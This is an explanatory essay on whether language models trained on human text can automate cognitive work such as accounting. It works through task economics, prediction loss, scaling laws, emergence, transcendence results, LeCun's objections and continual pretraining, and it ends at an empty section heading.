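# Can training on human knowledge automate cognitive work? The argument and the evidence by type of task

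## The claim, its origin and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a program that produces text, code and similar output, and it gets most of its abilities from training on human writing. Its developers first train it to predict how passages from a very large collection of text continue, then train it further on expert work, people's ratings of its answers and newer material. Some researchers argue that this process, if carried far enough, could automate much of paid cognitive work, such as bookkeeping, programming, legal drafting and analysis.

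Cognitive work has no exact definition. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, observed in *I Do Not Think It Means What You Think It Means* (2022) that physicists have had a precise measure of physical work, weight lifted through a height, since the nineteenth century. For work done with the mind, he noted, people rely on lists of occupations such as programmers, physicians, public accountants and lawyers. A rough rule, adequate for most purposes, is that work is cognitive if its product is information, a document or a decision.

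### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Human records (books, articles, code, manuals, correspondence, case files) contain much of what cognitive workers know.
2. A system trained to predict those records acquires the ability to do the work.
3. Where records are missing, people can produce them and developers can train on them.
4. So AI can automate much cognitive work.

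Premise 1 depends on how much of a job people write down. It is weaker the more workers rely on tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge they use but cannot fully state or have never recorded. Studies that compare what experts say about their work with what they actually do provide direct evidence on this premise.

The argument depends most on premise 2, since a person can read every textbook on surgery and still not be a surgeon. There may be theoretical reasons why predicting a text well requires something like the skill that went into writing it. Blind comparisons, in which judges rate a model's work and a professional's work without knowing which is which, also help to assess the premise.

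Researchers test premise 3 by training a model on material that existing text lacks and measuring whether it can then do what it could not do before. They disagree about whether collecting more data is enough or the training method itself has to change.

Someone could accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion. Jobs involve long chains of steps in which early mistakes spoil later work, and they require access to people and files, and sometimes legal authority to sign. Tests on long projects, trials with workers, usage records and employment data show whether ability leads to finished work, and economists' forecasts extrapolate from this evidence. The word "much" is also vague, since it could mean a fifth of all tasks or nine tenths, so results for particular types of task are more informative than a single verdict.

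### From written rules to learned examples

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, by the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), gave an earlier answer to the question of which work computers can do. It begins with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to holes in punched cards. Like the loom, a modern computer executes stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency. The paper therefore calls a task "routine" if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code.

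On the routine side of office work they placed record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. On the nonroutine side stood medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing others, and forming and testing hypotheses. They predicted that computers would replace people in the routine group and make people in the nonroutine group more productive. A short production function expresses the idea:

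Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The equation adds routine labour and computers, so a firm can swap one for the other, and the wage for routine work falls with the price of computers. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so the firm cannot do without it, and each hour of it yields more when the firm has more routine labour or computers.

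The prediction worked well for computers that ran on written instructions. Autor and colleagues tested it on US data from 1960 to 1998, ranking task content against its distribution in 1960. Average routine cognitive content started at the 50th percentile, rose slightly by 1970 and fell to about the 44th by 1998. Nonroutine analytic content rose to about the 59th percentile, and nonroutine interactive content (directing, planning, dealing with people) rose to the 62nd. Routine work declined mainly in the industries that were computerising fastest, and the model could account for 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

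The other tasks were hard to program because a programmer has to tell the computer every step, and people cannot say how they do these tasks. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described such knowledge in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." Autor (2014) named the obstacle Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. His examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

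He also described two ways past it. One is for engineers to change the surroundings so that the task no longer requires tacit knowledge. Robots fit windshields on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but a technician still replaces the broken windshield on a customer's car. A firm does the same with office work when it makes its suppliers send invoices in one standard format. This matters for the argument above because a task can be automated without any machine acquiring what the worker knew. Autor and colleagues had made a related point about cash machines, which took over much of a bank teller's job even though they could not verify a signature or make conversation.

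The other way is machine learning, which Autor called an "end-run" around the paradox. In his example, a programmer who defines a chair by its legs, seat and back will exclude chairs that have no back, but if she relaxes the definition, she will include tables. A learning system instead infers statistically, from a large set of labelled pictures, which features go with the label "chair". Nobody has to state what makes a chair a chair, so the method seems to avoid Polanyi's obstacle.

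Autor was cautious about how far this would go. Some computer scientists expected such systems to match people given more data and computing power, while others suspected that they would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. That doubt still matters for paid work such as auditing, where much of the fee is for dealing with the few unusual transactions.

The economists Gans, Goldfarb and Agrawal centred their book *Prediction Machines* on learning from examples. They define prediction as using information one has to generate information one lacks, which includes labelling a photograph as well as forecasting. Prediction matters because it is an input to nearly every decision, but it is only one input. In a companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they separated prediction from judgment, which they defined as working out how good or bad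 an outcome would be when nobody can write that down beforehand. They wrote that no machine could yet do this.

Agrawal and colleagues did not treat the line between prediction and judgment as fixed, however. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a cost it missed, the intervention becomes a training example, and with enough examples prediction can replace judgment. This is an early form of premise 3. They named three limits to it: workers who expect to be replaced have a reason to sabotage the training, privacy keeps some data out of reach, and some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to learn from. Money or law can ease the first two limits. The third is harder to overcome, because cooperation can't supply observations of events that have hardly ever happened.

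### How a language model is trained

The chair recogniser needed people to label its pictures, and a system for sorting email would have needed a different set of labels. Scott, who built only systems of this kind for his first decade or more in machine learning, called the labelling time-consuming and expensive. Pretraining removed much of the need for it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of human writing. It reads part of a passage, assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and then adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and the same model can afterwards be used for many purposes.

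Scott gave the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on general text. It turned out to have learned enough about programming languages to write code that was not in its training data, and OpenAI later adapted it into a model specialised for code. Scott asked whether such a model recalls answers that someone else has already worked out, or has compressed what it read into something that solves new problems. He leaned towards the second view but noted that the debate continued. He also spoke throughout of tools that help people with their cognitive work, which is a weaker claim than the conclusion above.

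A model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text. Given a client's question about tax, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training turns it into a system that carries out requests, using demonstrations of good answers, human ratings or scored attempts. In the last method, called reinforcement learning, the model tries a task and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Continued training updates an existing model with newer or more specialised data, such as this year's tax rules, which avoids training a new one from scratch.

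An agent is a language model that can use tools such as files, a browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) over many steps to finish a piece of work. For example, an agent with access to a bank statement and a ledger can try to reconcile them, rather than just explain how to do it, as a chatbot would.

These methods change what Polanyi's paradox implies for premise 1. Experts cannot state what they know, but a learning system can learn from a record of their behaviour instead. Some direct evidence suggests that this record contains more of their knowledge than their own accounts do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers had language models study experts' conversations and write out the tacit knowledge in them. This material improved later responses more than the experts' own accounts did, and it also helped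 to pass knowledge on to novices. The result supports premise 1, but it comes from work that is easy to record, because the conversation is itself the job and a transcript captures nearly all of it.

Other work leaves no transcript. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises Collins and Thorne's argument about how scientists decide which papers deserve attention. They argue that this judgment forms in talk within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot currently reach it. They also argue that much of the models' apparent progress consists of people writing down and formalising what they used to say aloud, so the intelligence remains with the people. For automation, it may not matter whether the intelligence lies with the people or the models. If automation requires writing the knowledge down, the objection to premise 1 becomes a question about premise 3, namely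 whether the groups will let anyone record them and whether the recordings capture what the members understood. The argument does imply that automation will continue to depend on people wherever the knowledge keeps changing.

### Four questions about one accountant

Claims about AI and work tend to conflate what AI can do in a test, what people use it for, what it does unaided, and what happens to jobs. An accountant's work shows how much these can differ.

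The usual unit for such questions is the task, a piece of work within an occupation. Most researchers take their tasks from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks of almost 1,000 occupations. An accountant's tasks include preparing accounts, checking records and advising on tax. Tasks are a better unit than jobs because a machine may be able to do some of a job's tasks but not others. In accounting, for example, Autor and colleagues reported that computers had taken over bookkeepers' calculations, but they included setting up and maintaining a company's accounting system among their examples of nonroutine work.

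A test measures performance on a task that somebody has prepared. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give an early example from tax. Profits from trading securities may count as business income or as capital gains, depending on how often the owner trades and how long she holds the securities. Blue J Legal built software that predicts how a court would classify the profits and claimed 90 percent accuracy. But the user has to enter the facts. For an accountant with a shoebox of receipts and a vague client, establishing the facts may be most of the work, and the accuracy score does not measure that part.

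Use is separate from capability. An accounting firm may not use a capable tool because client data are confidential, checking takes too long or the software costs more than a junior's time. Staff may also use a tool heavily for things it does badly. Estimates of exposure, which rate how far AI could speed up or perform a task, do not measure use.

Automation means that AI completes a task to an acceptable standard without a person doing or correcting it. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does, directs or corrects the task. Suppose an agent reconciles a hundred accounts and gets ninety-five right. If nobody knows which five are wrong, someone has to check all hundred, so this is augmentation. If software reliably flags the doubtful accounts, a person needs to check only those, and most of the task is automated even though the agent is no more accurate.

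The dividing line can also depend on whose job it is. O*NET lists "Prepare responses to correspondence containing routine inquiries" as a task for executive assistants and eight other occupations. Agrawal and colleagues argued that when Gmail began to suggest short replies, it automated the assistant's part of the task, which was to draft options for a boss, while a loan clerk with the same feature still had to decide what to send. Even in the assistant's case, the boss still has to choose a reply.

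The absence of a person also doesn't prove that the machine does the task as well as a person would. In a 2018 model by Agrawal and colleagues, people with limited attention leave some decisions to a machine, even when their own judgment would improve the result, because they do more good by concentrating on higher-stakes cases. For example, a partner who accepts automated expense claims without checking them in order to study a merger is behaving sensibly, even though some of the claims will be wrong.

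The effect on employment is even less direct. If software halves the hours needed to prepare a set of accounts, a firm may cut staff, or it may lower its fees and win clients who used to manage without an accountant. Pay depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson (2026) compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks in *Beyond Job Displacement* and concluded that when automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, less expert workers drop out and wages rise. When it removes the most complex tasks, more people qualify for the remaining work, and their entry tends to lower wages. Two accountants could therefore report the same number of automated hours but see their pay move in opposite directions, if one lost data entry and the other lost difficult tax questions.

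## Theory: how predicting human text can produce the ability to do tasks

Premise 2 of the argument holds that a system which learns to predict records of work learns to do the work. Pretraining lowers the average penalty on the model's predictions, and at some points in a text the model can lower it further only by working out what the author worked out. People disagree about how much of the work a model can learn this way, because authors have limited ability and do much of their work without writing it down.

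### The prediction objective

A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training minimises the loss, L:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

T is the number of tokens in the training text, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is measured in nats. The penalty for a token is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

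An invoice reads "net 1,200, tax 20%, total", and the next token is the total, 1,440. A model that has learned only that an amount comes next might give 1,440 a probability of 1/1000, for a loss of 6.9 nats. If it learns that totals exceed the net amount and, in a case like this, stay under 2,000 and end in zero, it can spread its probability over about 80 numbers, and the loss falls to 4.4. A model that can calculate the total, and gives 1,440 a probability of 0.9, has a loss of 0.1. Every adjustment toward arithmetic lowers the loss, even though the model is trained only to predict text.

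Memorising the answers would also lower the loss, but a list covering 100,000 net amounts at five tax rates needs 500,000 entries. One multiplication rule covers them all, as well as amounts that never appeared in training. A model has limited capacity, and the rule can take up less of it than the list once the data contain enough different invoices.

The same example shows why models learn rare skills late. If such totals occur once in a million tokens, learning to calculate them lowers the average loss by only about 0.000007 nats. Spelling, grammar and stock phrases affect almost every sentence, so learning them lowers the loss far more, and a model learns them first.

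A good predictor also has to infer things the text never states. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as the product of a hidden context. If the hidden context is friends in a bar, a sentence about ordering probably continues with beer or wine, but someone who saw only the last few words could also expect a three-course menu. For an invoice, the hidden context might be the country whose tax rules apply, which the model would have to infer from the address or currency.

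### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT-3

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured how much predicting text depends on knowledge in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He defined the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits (bits) each letter needs under the most efficient encoding. If all 26 letters were equally likely, it would be 4.7 bits. Knowing how common each letter is lowers it to 4.14, knowing which letters follow which lowers it to 3.56, and statistics over stretches of eight letters lower it to about 2.3.

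To go further, Shannon needed a predictor that knew English, so he used a person. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the right letter after each guess. In one passage of 129 characters, the subject got 89 right. More context made the guesses much more accurate. With one preceding letter, the best first guess is right 29 percent of the time, while the subject was right 58 percent of the time with five letters and 80 percent with a hundred. Shannon concluded that long-range structure reduces the entropy of literary English to about one bit per letter. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii pointed out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that this estimate rested on a single subject.

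Shannon attributed the subject's success to an enormous implicit knowledge of the language. This is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and the experiment measures it. Shannon also saw that prediction amounts to compression. If the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses, the twin could reconstruct the text from only the letters the subject failed to guess. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also describes the training loss of today's models in terms of compression.

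Shannon's subject already knew English. Researchers later asked whether a machine could learn it from prediction alone and use that knowledge for other tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford and colleagues reported early, rather weak evidence that OpenAI's GPT-2 could. When they put "TL;DR:" after an article, the model wrote something like a summary, because summaries tend to follow that phrase on the internet. The summaries often got details wrong and scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

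*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its input, with no further training. Given examples of addition, it added two-digit numbers almost without error and three-digit numbers correctly about 80 percent of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit sums right. These results showed that a text predictor can acquire skills nobody trained it for, and that some of these skills appear only in larger models.

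### Scaling laws, and what they leave out

By 2020 researchers had noticed that loss falls along a regular curve. According to the short history in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Rosenfeld and colleagues found that it follows a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between the two. Their formula takes its name, Chinchilla, from the model they built with it:

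L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the loss that arises because the model is too small to represent everything, and B/D^b is the loss that arises because it was trained on too little text. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable.

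The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in the paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The first fit was off because the fitting program stopped too early, and rounding in the published figures added to the error. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla, based on their other two methods.

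The refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97 nats per token for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. No amount of training removes 1.82 of that loss, while limited model size and limited data each add 0.08. Because the exponents are small, halving the size term takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about seven times as much text. The exponents are also nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this is why the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute budgets grow.

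The balance between model size and data affected what models could do. Chinchilla was a quarter the size of Gopher, an earlier model, but was trained on four times as much data with the same computing budget. In the conference version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training*, Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests and averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects.

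Later work has qualified the recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may train a small model on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models keep learning in these longer runs, but more slowly than the formula predicts. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the beginning of an explanation for the curves themselves. It derives the exponent for limited data from statistical properties of text and checks it against real corpora.

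The formula predicts a model's overall loss, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. Suppose a developer doubles both Chinchilla's parameters and its data, which takes four times as much computation. The formula predicts that loss will fall by about 0.034 nats. Getting the invoice totals right would lower loss by only 0.000007 nats, roughly 5,000 times less, so the overall loss could match the prediction exactly whether or not the new model had learned to add tax.

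In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored about as well as chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such abilities as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered that the jumps may come from the scoring, a view that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses as the "mirage" hypothesis. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit total and counts only a completely correct answer. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The mirage matters less for automation than it might seem,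 because a client also has no use for an invoice total with only four of its five digits right.

Changing the scoring does not remove every jump in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored two multiple-choice exams with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct choice. Performance still began to improve only after the loss had dropped below a certain level. They proposed defining an emergent ability by that level of loss rather than by model size.

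More recent evidence suggests that smooth improvement on a given task is less common than either side's examples imply. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Details of the set-up could also change the trend. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. The second study's models had at most a billion parameters, so these results are better evidence of how hard it is to forecast from small experiments than of what large models can do.

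Loss combined with knowledge of the training data is a better guide to what a model can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, including ones nobody could have named beforehand. This breaks down when the data differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that open models with equal average loss performed differently on particular tasks. It attributes this to averaging, which gives every token equal weight, so a token holding an invoice total counts no more than a comma. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that post-training on tasks like those in the test can make progress look more regular than it is. A firm therefore has to test a model on invoices to find out whether it can process them.

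### Whether the authors set a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model that learns by predicting what people write could become better than they are. He reasoned that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, because the writer often knows something the reader has yet to find out.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The person writing the list picks 43 and 47, multiplies them and writes "2,021, 43, 47". A model that has just read 2,021 has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is practically impossible when the primes are large, even though multiplying them is still easy. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, because the scientists ran an experiment to get the figure that the model has to predict.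 Similarly, an auditor who writes that a company lent money to its director has seen the bank letters, but a model given only the accounts would have to detect the loan from those.

Predicting which errors a particular bookkeeper will make, for example, requires knowing both the correct entry and the bookkeeper's habits. Yudkowsky compared a model that does this to an actress who convincingly plays an error-prone person without being error-prone herself.

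The argument shows that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, but not that any model will improve that far. For example, the objective rewards factoring large numbers into primes, yet Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't manage it. Yudkowsky had also called the training task harder than being a human, and a reader replied in the discussion under the essay that human pursuits have no ceiling at human ability either. The same reader thought the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer train on human text alone.

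A model that predicts text faithfully will continue a sloppy ledger sloppily, even if it could write correct accounts. Its output may therefore not show the skill it has, and bringing out that skill takes post-training, or at least a suitable request.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, approached the ceiling from the other side. They asked whether a pure imitator could beat the people it imitates, and proved when it can. In their set-up, k experts answer questions. For a question x, expert i gives answer y with probability f_i(y|x). A perfect learner that sees all their answers ends up with the average of the experts:

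f(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ f_i(y|x)

Transcendence here means scoring higher than the best single expert. Drawing answers at random from the experts' averaged probabilities can never achieve this, because the expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The objection is therefore right about models that answer this way.

The result changes when the model favours its most probable answers. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always gives the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature produces transcendence exactly when the most probable answer scores better, on average, than the best expert.

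Suppose three accountants classify the same expenses, and each gets a different third of them wrong. Each scores 67 percent, and so, on average, does a model that samples at random from their pooled answers. But two of the three are right on every expense, so a model that picks the most probable answer is in effect taking a majority vote, and it scores 100 percent. If all three accountants misread the same tax rule, the majority answer will be wrong too.

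To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on games from a database of about a billion played on the chess site Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, set to three levels of strength.

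At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The gain came mostly from a few decisive positions where weak players often blunder, but in different ways. The share of all positions in which the 1000 model chose the best move rose only from 23 to 30 percent.

The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger players' moves varied less and suggested that this was the reason. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player lacks some of the understanding that a 2000-rated player has. They state that the effect consists of removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Removing errors is still very useful in paid work, since many of the mistakes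 in routine accounts are slips, but it is less useful to a client who pays for the best specialist in the field.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting and two other ways a model can outperform every individual author it learns from. It tests all three on invented facts, which the models could not have seen elsewhere. In the voting test, each simulated expert knew 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on data from 100 of these experts answered over 80 percent of questions correctly.

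The next route is to draw on a different expert for each subject. The model came close to perfect accuracy, although no expert knew more than a tenth of the facts. This worked only if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. A model can thus combine what tax lawyers know about tax with what engineers know about engineering, provided that each group writes mostly about its own field. This condition may well fail on popular subjects, where uninformed people write as freely as informed ones.

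The last route is to combine what different experts know into an answer that none of them could give alone. One expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that person was born, but saying where the company's founder was born takes both facts. This proved much harder. The model knew nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34 percent of the combined questions correctly, against 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. Varied phrasing in the training data raised the figure to 37 percent, and having the model write out the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, raised it above 60. Much professional work requires combining knowledge in this way. A claim for a research tax credit, for instance, needs both an engineer's knowledge and an accountant's. However, these were small models on an artificial task, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework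 does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Text that records results but not the work

Another objection is that most documents show the result of work but not the steps that led to it. An invoice shows the total but not the multiplication, and a contract shows the clause both sides accepted but not the ones they rejected. Yudkowsky raised the same point to show how demanding prediction is, since people may spend hours or days on a text, but a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of internal steps. The point can equally be used against him, because if those steps are too few to redo the work, a model will learn how the result usually looks. It may then produce a contract clause that reads well but doesn't protect either side.

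The gain from writing out the founder's name suggests that writing intermediate steps is part of the answer. A model that first writes "20% of 1,200 is 240" turns one hard prediction into two easy ones. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so it can spend more steps on a harder problem. Human text also contains a fair amount of this intermediate work, in worked solutions, successive versions of computer code and long email threads. Where such material is missing, experts can write it, or developers can use reinforcement learning and let the model find the steps.

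The remaining obstacle is information that was never recorded. Suppose a supplier sends invoices that look identical up to the total, but on three in ten the total includes a discount agreed over the telephone. The best possible predictor gives the discounted figure a probability of 0.3 and the full one 0.7, for an average penalty of 0.61 nats. A larger model or more data of the same kind will not lower it. In the scaling formula, this loss is part of E, which looks like pure chance but partly consists of things that somebody knew. A clerk who took the telephone call would get these invoices right with no more skill than the model.

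An agent that could read the notes from the call would do as well as the clerk. The limit here is access to information, which a firm can often provide, so the objection weakens premise 2 less than it appears to. The objection is stronger when people act on reasons they never put into words.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan. He proposes training this model largely on video and similar data to predict an abstract description of what happens next instead of every detail.

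Part of LeCun's argument compares amounts of data. In talks he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He infers that most of what people know about the world comes from outside language.

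The usual reply is that predicting text well requires a model of whatever the text describes. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to a neuroscience theory that the brain builds its world model by constantly predicting its next sensory input. The chess experiment gives the reply some support. Models trained only on lists of moves played reasonable chess, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models' internal states distinguished winning positions from losing ones. But the moves of a chess game determine the position completely, whereas a written description of a building site leaves out nearly everything about the site.

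This distinction limits what LeCun's argument implies for cognitive work. A ledger, a contract or a computer program consists of text, so a model that reads it has the thing itself rather than a description of it. But a surveyor judging whether a crack in a wall is dangerous relies on the kind of knowledge LeCun has in mind. LeCun could be right about human-level intelligence, and much office work could still be automated. Developers have also partly addressed his argument by training language models on images as well as text.

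His other well-known argument concerns length. A model that writes one token after another has some chance of error, e, at each of them. If errors are independent and each one is fatal, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

P = (1 − e)^n

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, the probability that its whole output is correct is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and under 1 percent for 5,000. On this view, a model cannot do long tasks unless its individual steps are perfect.

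The algebra is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful. Many errors do no harm, and others can be detected. If a ledger doesn't balance, for example, an agent can go back and look for the mistake. If a model detects and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to one in ten thousand, and the chance of producing 5,000 tokens without one rises from under 1 percent to 61 percent. The argument then depends on how often a model detects its own mistakes. No theory of prediction gives that rate, and it probably differs a great deal between a ledger that has to balance and a legal opinion that nobody will test for years.

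## Training experiments: adding knowledge that existing text lacks

When existing text lacks what a worker knows, the argument relies on premise 3, that people can supply it. Two researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made a stronger claim than most about this premise in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Sholto Douglas said that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data, even if nobody improved the algorithms further. Trenton Bricken expected this automation within five years. He said developers might have to "hand spoon every single task to the model", but he thought the data were easy enough to collect and the work valuable enough to justify the cost.

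In a separate forecast that did not assume a halt in progress, Douglas said AI able to fill a white-collar job would very likely arrive within two years and almost certainly within five. The claim about existing algorithms matters more here because, if it is true, automation would mainly require collecting data.

Patel (2025) disagreed in an essay the following month, estimating that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast, and rated them five out of ten. One model could rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person, unlike the model, learned his preferences. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with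 practice.

Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. Each student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes notes for the next one. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become. Patel argued that people who use language models can likewise only improve the written instructions.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that some extra training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet made such training easy for customers to do. He thought models learn worse on the job than people because they are less reliable at judging their own work and learn less from each example. He considered both differences matters of degree. But he shared Patel's doubt that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

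Neither side has changed its view much since. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) reports that Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026 to continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning from new experience without losing what it already knew. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and in February 2026 that it might not need to be solved. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still held that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people if it keeps only written notes between sessions, and he still described continual learning as a future development.

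### Updating a model with new text

When developers simply continue training a finished model on new text, the model tends to learn little or to forget much of what it knew. Both problems depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. During pretraining, developers usually raise the rate to a peak and then lower it to about a tenth of that. The low rate helps the model converge, but at that rate new text hardly changes it.

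Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, studied "re-warming", which means raising the learning rate again before training on new data. A higher rate produces larger updates, which overwrite more of what the model learned earlier. Because a model stores information across shared parameters, an adjustment that fits the new text can make a previously correct answer wrong. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

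Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, combined re-warming, a second gradual decrease in the learning rate, and replay, which mixes some of the old text into the new. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on one large English collection, then on another with 5 percent replayed text. In a harder test, the new text was German and the replayed share was 25 percent. In both tests, the updated model roughly matched a model trained from scratch on both collections together, in final loss and average test scores. A 10-billion-parameter model did the same in the English test.

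Continued training saves more computation with each update. Suppose a developer adds as much new text each year as the original run contained. Retraining from scratch takes as much computation as two original runs in the first year, three in the second and six in the fifth. Over five years that adds up to 20 runs, compared with five for continued training. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the same methods to train an existing model on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30 percent replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

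This is good evidence that developers can keep a general model up to date. It is weaker evidence that they can teach a model one firm's business, because every collection in these experiments held at least 100 billion tokens. An accounting firm with 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each has 10 million tokens, at least ten thousand times fewer.

### Facts that few documents contain

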